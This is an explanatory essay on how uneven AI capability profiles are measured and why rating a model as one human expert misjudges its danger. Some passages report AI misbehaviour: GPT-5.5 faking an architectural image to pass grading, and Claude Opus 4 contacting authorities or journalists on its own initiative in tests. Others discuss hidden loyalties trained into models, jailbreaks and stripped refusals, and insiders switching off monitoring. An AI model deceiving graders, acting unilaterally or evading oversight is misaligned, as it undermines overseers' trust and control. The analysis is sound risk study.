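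The chance figures assume that all wrong answers are equally tempting, which is rarely true. People also choose the same wrong answer when they fall for the same trick question. Some of the official answers are also wrong. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the test behind the Helm figures, contain errors. If two models both give the correct answer to a question whose official answer is wrong, they are counted as sharing a mistake. This may explain part of the extra agreement among accurate models. The real correlation is probably somewhat weaker than the table suggests, but only a large number of these errors could account for all of it.

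Using many models may not protect against errors if the models' judgments are correlated. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that ranked the same applicants for the same job, each with a randomly chosen model, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or 0.3%, if the rankings had been independent. Some of those rejected by every employer may have been unsuitable, and good judges would agree about them. But when one model misjudges an applicant, the applicant has a smaller chance of an interview elsewhere than the number of employers suggests.

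Shared errors also make a model a less reliable reviewer of another model's work than its own accuracy implies. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it gave weaker models too much credit because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

Copies of one model should be more alike still, since they have the same weights. They differ only in the text they work on and in the randomness that most software adds when picking each token. A new copy may well avoid a mistake that arose during a session, for instance because an early error misled the agent, if it has not seen that error. Nikolaiev makes this point about tunnel vision in *The Underrated Advantage of AI*. He accepts that a thousand copies are less diverse than a thousand different models, but argues that they provide fresh attention, which human teams find hard to supply in quantity. But if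 a mistake comes from the weights, such as a false belief about a chemical, every copy is likely to repeat it.

### What repeated attempts can achieve

Someone with many instances can also give all of them the same problem and hope that one succeeds. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

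With *p* = 0.3 and independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 83%. But an average success rate of 30% can also come from a mixture of problems. Suppose the model can never solve half of them and solves the rest on 60% of attempts. One attempt succeeds on 30% of problems overall, but further attempts help only with the half it can solve.

| Attempts per problem | Every problem has *p* = 0.3 | Half have *p* = 0.6 and half are out of reach |
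|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | just under 50% |
| Any number | approaches 100% | never exceeds 50% |

Distinguishing these two cases requires repeated runs, not just a single-attempt score. METR's repeated runs suggest that a model's chance of success varies a good deal from task to task.

In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues found that an open model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts at each. Tests with a single attempt can therefore badly understate what a persistent user could get from a model. Still, if each attempt had an independent 15.9% chance of fixing any given bug, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them.

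These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, so they are useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. A program can often check software or formal proofs. Where no such check exists, people usually take the most common answer, which is risky because errors are correlated. If each instance has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 60% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, a vote among 101 instances picks the wrong answer about 98% of the time. Failed attempts may also have consequences outside the computer. A proof checker can reject a thousand wrong proofs with little computation, but a failed laboratory procedure uses up materials and days of work, and a failed attempt to deceive someone may make that person suspicious of the next one.

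## Measuring how uneven the profile is

Like an average success rate, a grade such as "PhD-level" hides which tasks a model can do and which it can't. Researchers try to recover that detail by building a capability profile. They choose a list of abilities, test people and models on each one, and convert the results to a common scale. The conversion is necessary because raw scores depend on how hard a test is. A model that scores 60% on one test and 80% on another may be further ahead of people on the first.

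### Choosing the abilities

Psychologists already have a list of human mental abilities. In 1993 John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of human test results, looking for tests on which the same people tended to do well. His work became part of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which places a general mental ability above a dozen or so broad ones, such as reasoning and visual processing, and many narrow skills below those.

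Dan Hendrycks and colleagues applied this theory to AI in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They tested models on ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
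| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total was more than twice GPT-4's, but both models scored zero on memory storage because neither could retain what it learned in a session. Adding up points lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, which isn't possible in many jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that a system with 90 points but no memory storage would in effect have amnesia. They also warned that developers can disguise such gaps, for example by using a very long context window in place of lasting memory.

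These ten headings describe how abilities cluster in people, and abilities may cluster differently in models. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, add that a list based on human cognition can leave out skills that only machines have. (They work at Google DeepMind and are not the group that measured how much models memorize.)

In 2025 Lexin Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for what a question demands of whoever answers it, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of particular subjects. Each scale runs from 0 to 5. They used GPT-4o to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on these scales. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. METR's time horizon is similar, but the only demand it uses is the time a human needs to do the task.

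Because the scales apply to any question, they can also predict how a model will do on questions it has not attempted. The predictions for GPT-4o were right about 88% of the time, although always predicting success for a strong model would also be fairly accurate. The method can detect only the difficulties that its scales describe. For example, counting the coffee mugs without steam looks easy to a person, so such a profile would probably predict that a model gets it right.

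Employers and governments tend to care more about job tasks. Morris and colleagues mention the American O\*NET database, with 232 work activities, and the European ESCO classification, with about 14,000 skills. These lists are easy to interpret but too long to test in full, and any selection from them is partly arbitrary. They also go out of date as AI changes jobs.

### The jaggedness index

To reduce a profile to one number, Morris and colleagues first express each result in terms of how much people differ from one another. If a model scores *x* on a test where people average *μ* with a standard deviation of *σ*, its *z*-score is

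*z* = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*.

A *z* of 1 puts the model one standard deviation above the human average. Since a model can be so far ahead of people that one test would swamp all the others, any value above 3 counts as 3, and any value below −3 as −3. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of these clipped scores across *N* tests:

*J* = √[(1/*N*) Σ(*z*<sub>*i*</sub> − *z̄*)²],

where *z̄* is their mean. A model that leads or trails people by the same amount on every test has an index of zero.

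Their worked example uses the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, and ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of the ARC puzzle sets.

| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
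| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tests, the index is half the distance between the two *z*-scores. It is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model has a more even profile on these tests.

Much of that fall comes from the limits of the tests. The AIME has 15 questions, so a perfect score gives a *z* of (15 − 6.24)/3.5 = 2.50. Gemini 3 Pro could gain at most 0.21 more in mathematics but 1.10 in visual reasoning, so nearly any further progress would make its profile look more even. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of 0.47, even if it could also prove new theorems but still failed slightly harder visual puzzles.

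The human groups also differ. The AIME average comes from students who qualified through an earlier competition, and the ARC average from people recruited online. Most adults would solve few AIME questions, so both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics if they were compared with most adults. The models' indices would then be 2.01 and 1.26.

People also have uneven profiles. Suppose scores on the two tests are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.3 across people, which is plausible for tests of different abilities. About one person in eight would then have an index of at least 0.91, and about one in ninety would have an index of at least 1.50. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro's profile would be unusual for a person, while Gemini 3 Pro's would not.

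Morris and colleagues offer the example only to illustrate the method, and two tests are too few to show whether models' profiles are becoming more even. If both models had a *z* of −2 on a third test, the index would *rise* from 1.70 to 1.76. A useful index needs many tests on which models still score well below the maximum, and a record of why the researchers chose them.

### Unevenness within a profession

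In tests of job tasks, a model's success can vary greatly even within one line of work. For OpenAI's GDPval test, introduced in 2025, professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, and other professionals compared a model's work with a person's without knowing which was which. The best model at first was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work was judged at least as good as the person's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83% for GPT-5.4.

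Scores on the Remote Labor Index are much lower. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) gave agents real freelance projects and had people judge whether the results were as good as the freelancers' own. The index has 240 projects from 23 fields, which represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Scale Labs later listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25%. By 10 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Better software explains part of the earlier rise. The Center for AI Safety added a second agent to criticise the first one's work and allowed Fable 5 to spend $150 per project, compared with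 $50 for other models.

Welingelichte Kringen reports that agents do best on sound effects, logos, reports and data collection, and worst on projects whose parts must fit together, such as a 3D model of a house. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on projects that took humans longer. Models could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but they took minutes to produce digital art that would take a person hours. METR's time horizon therefore cannot summarise performance on this kind of work, although it suits software tasks fairly well.

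GDPval's instructions are also unusually helpful, at 337 words on average. In *DAYJOB*, Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026) tested agents on requests closer to what a busy colleague would write. Their healthcare requests average 49 words and come with about 20 files, some of them irrelevant or out of date. In one finance task, the agent has to decide whether anything should stop a fund's first reports from going to the client. Someone has entered a share price in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears in the files as $26 million. In case studies, agents used wrong inputs like this in analyses that were otherwise consistent.

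An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, and the median healthcare task has 47.5 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 24.7% of healthcare attempts. An agent with an independent 97% chance of meeting each of 48 criteria would pass about 23%, so work can be mostly right and still have a low pass rate. But the hypothetical agent would meet at least 90% of the criteria in about 98% of attempts, and Opus 5.5 did so in only 62.4%. Its mistakes evidently cluster, with many in some attempts and few or none in others.

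A Claude model graded the work behind these figures, which is a reason for caution. On the Remote Labor Index, an automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. GPT-5.5 faked one architectural picture with an image generator, and detecting this required opening the underlying 3D model. DAYJOB's criteria are more specific, so its grader may be more reliable.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) tested agents on projects that experts in 55 fields had already completed. The best agent fully passed 24.0% of the tasks, and no agent passed more than one of the 38 hardest. The researchers traced about three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which they blame on a lack of specialised knowledge. Models know a lot about most fields, so what they lack is probably tacit knowledge of how professionals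 work. For example, agents often improvised scripts where an expert would have used the usual software.

| Test | What the agent receives | Standard for success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A detailed brief, usually with no more than one file | At least as good as a professional's work | 83% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | An expert's past project, with its software | Full marks from an automatic grader | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026) |
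| Remote Labor Index | A freelance brief with the client's files | At least as good as the freelancer's work | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| DAYJOB, healthcare | A short request with about 20 files | Every criterion met | 24.7% (Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026) |

The Agents' Last Exam score comes from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. This version uses a revised set of 122 tasks, so the score is not directly comparable with the 24.0%.

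The standard for success matters as much as the type of work. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study in which models in late 2025 produced work that was usable without edits on about 65% of job tasks, but never had more than a 50% chance of producing superior work. Even very high scores would not mean that a model could do a whole job, because the tasks in such tests are well defined and mostly self-contained (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*).

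Success also varies within AI research. In OpenAI's workplace figures, agents were far better at monitoring training runs than at writing code to run models for users. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) uses a simple economic model to show why such contrasts matter. If a job fails whenever one of its steps fails, its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Suppose a person has a 90% chance on each of ten steps, while an AI model has a 99% chance on nine of them and 20% on the last. The AI model's average is slightly higher, at 91%, but it completes the job only 18% of the time, compared with 35% for the person. If the person takes over the weak step and the AI model does the rest, together they succeed 82% of the time. Coey notes that many messy jobs are hard to divide this neatly.

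### Why profiles are uneven

In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner traced the unevenness partly to what developers can check. Reinforcement learning works well for mathematics, where a program can check answers immediately, but nobody can score a business strategy that quickly because its results may take years to appear. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, Arvind Narayanan says he thinks agents work better where errors do little harm. An agent that writes a research report can make mistakes without doing much harm, but a shopping agent's mistakes cost money.

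*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) finds that developers also disproportionately target a small group of skills that make up less than 5% of work in the United States. This may be why rival companies' models have similar profiles. Sun and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 both did best in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, and worst in education, where they scored below 25%. The researchers suggest that training includes far more tool-use tasks related to code than tasks from specialised professions. With only about 150 public tasks across 13 domains, though, some of these averages depend on a handful of tasks.

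Missing context is another cause. A programmer can paste much of a project into a model's context window. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages grants at Georgetown University and has to know which guidance is out of date, which official can approve an exception and how that official prefers to be contacted. Most of this isn't written down. OpenAI saw a simpler version of the problem on GDPval, where GPT-5 did worse when its instructions left out where to find the data and how to approach the task.

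Models also lack bodies. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds parts for his equipment, finds that they don't quite work and builds new ones. She doubts that an AI system without such experience could advise him as well as a scientist with decades in the laboratory. Robots fill only part of this gap. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, but mostly in limited settings, and that they are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

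The Remote Labor Index does not fit the first explanation very well. A program can check code much more easily than a logo, yet logos are among the agents' best work, while programming projects often fail. This is possibly because the programming projects include whole games and web applications, and a client judges a game on much more than whether its code passes tests. Image generators, which agents can use as tools, were also trained on vast numbers of pictures, so abundant data may compensate for the lack of a clear reward.

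### Will the gaps close?

Toner expects unevenness to continue because some work will remain hard to check and much context will not be recorded in any file. Models are also easier to use where everyone cooperates, as in a research group, than where customers, hackers or a military opponent try to mislead them. Her argument is about the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them, which a forecast based on one smooth curve leaves out. She does not claim that AI will stop improving or that it will never surpass people at everything.

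People who expect the gaps to close can point to how closely test scores move together. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues analysed about 100 openly available models and found that a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in their benchmark scores. In simplified form, model *m*'s score on benchmark *b* is

score = *a*<sub>*b*</sub> + *λ*<sub>*b*</sub>*g*<sub>*m*</sub>,

where *g*<sub>*m*</sub> is the model's general ability, *λ*<sub>*b*</sub> is how much that ability helps on the benchmark, and *a*<sub>*b*</sub> is a constant for the benchmark. If models keep gaining general ability, their scores should rise nearly everywhere, including where they are weak.

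This result is compatible with a great deal of jaggedness. If every model is poor at the same task, that lowers *a*<sub>*b*</sub> but does not affect how scores vary between models. The general factor therefore describes differences among models, not the differences between models and people that make a profile jagged. Whether a gap closes depends on *λ*<sub>*b*</sub> for that task and on whether people's scores leave models much room to exceed them on other tasks.

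Recent results support optimism that any particular weakness will be fixed. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixteenfold in about 13 months, and scores on ARC's puzzles and games rose even faster. But developers work hardest on weaknesses that a well-known test has exposed. Sun and colleagues observe that progress tends to accelerate once a field has a widely used benchmark. Researchers also keep looking for new tests that models fail. Popular benchmarks would therefore show one gap closing after another even if models weren't improving at tasks that nobody had turned into a test.

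Cotra and Narayanan disagree about how fast AI will change the world, but they agree that better evidence would come from testing how well training on plentiful data, such as games and code, transfers to messier tasks like booking travel. If the transfer is strong, developers could close many gaps without collecting data for each one. Outsiders can't easily run this test because they don't know what data companies have used to train their models.

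Coey thinks the gap between models' best and worst abilities is still growing, since their best abilities keep improving while every model so far makes basic mistakes at something. But he doubts that the weaknesses are permanent, because AI has already matched people at skills that evolution favoured, such as recognising faces and producing language. Either way, he argues, a model's worst ability is a poor guide to how advanced it is, because by the time a very jagged model matches people at its weakest task, it will be far ahead of them at most others.

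## Where the comparison with a single expert fails

Despite these uneven profiles, companies and governments still rate AI models by human levels of education and experience. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, likened GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student and the new model to a PhD-level expert in any subject. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, sorts hacking tasks by the experience a person would need. By then, models could complete half of the apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year's experience. The institute had also tested the first model that could complete tasks usually requiring more than ten years' experience.

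Developers' safety policies also use kinds of people to define some of the ability levels that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework set one such level at a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) refers to "world-leading specialists".

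The experience people need for a task is a fair guide to how hard it is for them, so it is reasonable to grade tasks this way. But the same grade is a poor description of a model that can do the task. A hacker with ten years' experience has learned much more than how to do that one task. The model may lack most of that other knowledge and skill, and it also has advantages that no hacker has.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

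Anthropic has partly moved away from defining thresholds by a kind of person. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The higher one was a "dramatic acceleration" in effective training compute, which combines the computation used in training with improvements in method. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 larger training runs had multiplied effective compute by 4.2 a year, better algorithms by 2.8 and later refinements of trained models by 3, or about 35 times a year in total. Two years of such growth in a single year would be a roughly thousandfold increase (35²).

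Anthropic's policy already had a test of pace before 2026, and an earlier version joined it to the test based on a person with an "or" in a single threshold. The test based on a person changed more. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July, no longer mentions an entry-level researcher. Anthropic now considers its threshold met if its models could replace *all* its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, still defined as two years' normal progress in one, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research.

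The old test was hard to apply because no model has the same combination of abilities as an entry-level researcher. It was also a poor measure of risk. One more junior researcher hardly affects a company's progress, but a model that can do the same work can run as thousands of copies. Models can also greatly speed up research without being able to replace any single employee, if people do the parts that the models can't. Measuring the pace of research covers both cases.

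Measuring pace is also different from measuring individual researchers' productivity, a distinction Anthropic clarified in April 2026. METR's figures show how large the difference can be. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said in polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. But benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

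The 12-fold and 1.9-fold figures are surprisingly consistent. If labour takes up about 51% of research time, as Anthropic's earlier estimate implied, then by Amdahl's law a 12-fold gain would speed up progress by a factor of 1.89. The match may be a coincidence, since the 12-fold figure is self-reported and applies only to the newest model, while the 1.9 is an average over a year. The formula also limits the speedup to not far above 1.9, whereas METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress.

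In November 2026 the two tests gave different results. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on the 10th Anthropic stated in a stock-market listing filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to replacing the whole research staff. Someone who asked only whether the model could do the researchers' jobs would have seen little cause for alarm.

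Pace is also a problematic measure, because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, and AI's contribution is hard to separate from that of extra staff or chips. In July Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be met if AI only offset a slowdown from other causes, so AI could be doing a large share of the research without triggering it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, yet most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed at that time. Ajeya Cotra,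 a METR researcher, later thought it had been, according to a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimate also applies to well-specified tasks, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* points out, so progress on messier work may be slower.

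Some proposed safeguards also target the pace of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to include speed limits that prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. No company would keep a newly hired researcher away from research for two weeks to slow its own progress. A delay makes sense for a model because a new version can replace every copy of the old one on its first day.

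### What the inference assumes

The single-expert inference is usually that a model is about as dangerous as one expert in a field because it passes a test that such experts can pass. This would follow if the model resembled the expert in every other way that affects danger.

An expert can do only one person's work. A 2023 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence estimated how many copies of GPT-4 could run on the chips used to train it. Training took about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations over four months, or 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> a second. Each token of output takes about 10<sup>12</sup> operations, so the chips could produce 3 million tokens a second, enough to work on 300,000 tasks at once at ten tokens a second each. The essay assumed that each new generation would have ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training data. Training would then take 100 times the computation and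 each token only ten times, so the number of copies would grow tenfold. After two generations, a company with a few hundred researchers could run tens of millions of copies. If each copy matched an average researcher, the company's research workforce would grow about 100,000-fold.

That calculation still uses the single-expert analogy but multiplies the expert. It is a reasonable approximation for harms that consist of many separate attempts, such as fraud, but much less reliable for one difficult project, because teams of agents often do no better than a single agent and copies tend to repeat each other's mistakes.

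Experts also mainly know one field. A chemist who wants to extort money from a company may need someone else to break into its computers and a third person to launder the payment. A model can advise on the chemistry, the break-in and the laundering. Its advice may be wrong in places, but the chemist no longer has to find two accomplices before starting.

A test score is also weaker evidence about a model than about a person. On the UK AI Security Institute's biology questions, specialists with doctorates or equivalent experience averaged 38%, and the best models of 2025 did up to 60% better, which would be about 61%. Yet those models had trouble designing a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish, and sometimes joined the right sequences in the wrong order. Newer models may have overcome this weakness, but a high score on the questions would not have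 revealed it.

A model has no hands, and its access to computers, money and confidential files depends entirely on what someone gives it. The same model may be nearly harmless in a chat window and dangerous with an administrator's password. Anthropic's threshold for AI systems that might sabotage the organisations using them takes this into account, requiring only "moderate capacity" for independent action and deception, combined with heavy reliance on the system and extensive access to sensitive assets. A mediocre employee with extensive access can do more damage than a brilliant outsider, and an AI system with the same access could also work around the clock.

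Human experts and models differ even more in their motives. Most people who know how to cause serious harm never do, because they don't want to or they fear prison, injury or disgrace. Their restraint is weak evidence of how a model will behave, since that depends on its training and instructions. A model has no family to protect or career to lose, but it also has no grudge against an employer.

The risk of misuse depends more on users' motives than on the model's. Suppose one adult in a million would use expert help to cause mass harm. Training one more human expert then adds a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous one, but a model with 100 million users would reach about a hundred such people. An assessment that treats the model as one more expert omits the risk from these users.

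### Which way the errors go

Some of these differences make the single-expert estimate too low, and others make it too high. The size of each error depends on the harm in question.

| Property of an AI system | Single-expert estimate of danger | Where the error is largest |
|---|---|---|
| Many copies | Too low | Harms made up of many separate attempts |
| Breadth of knowledge | Too low | Plans that would otherwise need several specialists |
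| Speed | Too low | Attacks that succeed before anyone can respond |
| Weak reliability on long tasks | Too high | Long plans that a single mistake would ruin |
| No hands-on skill | Too high | Laboratory work and manufacturing |
| Shared errors | Too high | Plans that rely on copies to check one another |

We have no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. A fraudster who sends a million messages loses almost nothing when most of them fail, so the number of copies matters far more than their reliability. In a covert operation that takes months and has one irreversible step, a thousand copies may add little if they all misunderstand that step.

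A person working with the system can also supply a skill it lacks, as in Coey's example of a job with one weak step. A low score for an AI system working alone may therefore be misleading if its likely user has that skill.

The two halves of the table are also likely to change at different rates. Copying and speed are basic features of software, while reliability on long tasks has been improving quickly. If that continues, the single-expert estimate will increasingly be too low. Shared errors may last longer, and they also affect defenders. A security team that checks its systems with the same model the attacker uses may overlook the same weaknesses, leaving it unprepared if the attacker finds one by other means.

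### Human helpers

People who plan something terrible usually need help, and the helpers may refuse or go to the police. In August 1991, members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that if AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group could seize power without persuading many people to cooperate. The leader of a government or company could make its AI workforce loyal to one person instead of to the institution. Someone involved in training a model could give it a loyalty hidden from later users. A few people could also keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

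If a plot needs 20 helpers and each has an independent 95% chance of going along with it, the chance that all of them do is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%. Real conspirators choose people they trust, and one person's decision affects another's, so the true figure could be higher or lower. But each extra helper is still another chance for the plot to fail. The main effect of a capable AI system may be that the plotters no longer need those 20 people. Comparing the system to a single expert misses this because it counts the system as just one more helper.

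Developers can also train a model to refuse to help with a coup. Every copy has the same training, and a developer can monitor what all of them do, which no employer could manage with human staff. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes even contacted the authorities or journalists when it found evidence of serious misconduct and its instructions encouraged bold action. Encouraging such reporting in real use would be risky, because a model can misread innocent documents as evidence of a crime.

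Because copies are so alike, though, their refusals don't add up the way people's do. If all 20 copies respond identically and the model has a 5% chance of refusing, there is a 95% chance that none of them refuses. The model would need a 64% chance of refusing to be as likely to stop the plan as the 20 people. Good training could push the refusal rate above that for an open request to help with a coup, but plotters can disguise their purpose, split the work into innocent-looking parts or look for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the model's refusals. A prompt that works on one copy will probably work on many others.

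Some models' refusals are becoming harder to bypass. The UK AI Security Institute needed about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, though it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Models whose weights anyone can download are much easier to misuse. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most refusals from Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200. Developers also can't monitor copies that run on other people's computers.

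Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar were especially concerned about people inside AI companies and governments, who may be able to change a model's training or switch off the monitoring. Anthropic recommends that companies with models past its AI research threshold prevent even their chief executives from bypassing the rules on how staff use them. It also recommends that these companies have strong evidence that nobody has deliberately trained dangerous goals into the models. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

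### Countries, hives and organisations

Several writers have suggested better comparisons than a single expert. The best known is Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined millions of AI instances, each surpassing a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. This comparison accounts for AI's breadth, its speed and the ability to run many copies at once. Amodei also stressed that even such a country would have to wait for experiments and human institutions.

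The comparison still treats every inhabitant as a well-rounded genius, which no current model is. It also implies more variety than copies of a model have, since people in a real country grew up in different homes and learned from different teachers. People in a country can also disobey their leaders, while copies might not, as the argument about human helpers shows.

AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, compares advanced future systems to a hive of thousands or millions of supergeniuses who coordinate perfectly and share information instantly. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested imagining a hostile superhuman AI as an entire alien civilisation that thinks millions of times faster than people.

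These comparisons are meant for systems well beyond today's. Instances of current systems take a lot of effort to coordinate. A model's writing speed is nowhere near millions of times a person's, even though signals travel millions of times faster in a computer than in a brain, because the model performs so many operations for each token. A hive better illustrates how alike copies are. Copies can respond in the same way to the same situation, and an investigator could easily mistake this for coordination.

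More modest comparisons, with a team or an organisation, may be more useful. A lone user gains roughly what a team would provide, including advice from several fields and help with routine work, although members of a human team are more likely to catch each other's mistakes. An organisation is a better comparison for agents working inside a company, because its capabilities depend on its procedures and permissions as well as its people. This comparison also suggests familiar precautions, such as separating duties, keeping records and restricting access. Anthropic's plans already include monitoring for suspicious behaviour by insiders, and it counts both people and AI systems as insiders. Unlike AI agents, however, an organisation's employees can resign or testify in court, and its managers can go to prison.

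If a person asks a chatbot for one piece of dangerous advice, it may be enough to treat the model as an instrument, like a reference book, because the person supplies the goal and does the work. This comparison is poor for an agent that takes actions nobody asked for.

### Is it a difference of kind?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between minds like ours but much faster, large groups of minds working together, and minds of higher quality. Critics of the single-expert analogy disagree about whether speed, memory and the number of minds alone would produce something different in kind from a human expert.

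One side argues that no group of chimpanzees would work out calculus, however long it had, while people with writing and enough time can apparently understand almost anything. On this view, a faster mind with a larger memory would reach answers sooner, but people could have reached the same answers eventually. The gap between apes and people may also be a misleading guide to any gap between people and AI. If people's advantage over apes comes mostly from language, which let them accumulate knowledge over generations, it may have been a one-off gain that AI can't repeat.

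The other side replies that copying could be such a gain, since it passes on a whole skill at once. A larger working memory might also let a mind grasp ideas with too many interacting parts for a person to keep track of, even with pen and paper. No experiment has shown that current models have such ideas. The difficulty of reading the Navier–Stokes proof is not enough evidence, because a proof can also be hard to read when it is badly written.

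A large enough difference of degree can pose the same risk as a difference of kind. If defenders have a month to fix a weakness, it doesn't matter to them whether people could have found the fix in fifty years. The distinction matters more for choosing safeguards. If a system's power comes from many instances of roughly human ability, its operators can restrict communication between them, read their messages and have some of them check the others. They could do much less about one mind whose reasoning nobody can follow. Some researchers doubt that this difference would last, because a large group of instances that communicate freely for long enough could become just as hard to supervise. Operators would have to impose the restrictions early, and the system would do somewhat less useful work as a result.

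### "Human-level" as a threshold

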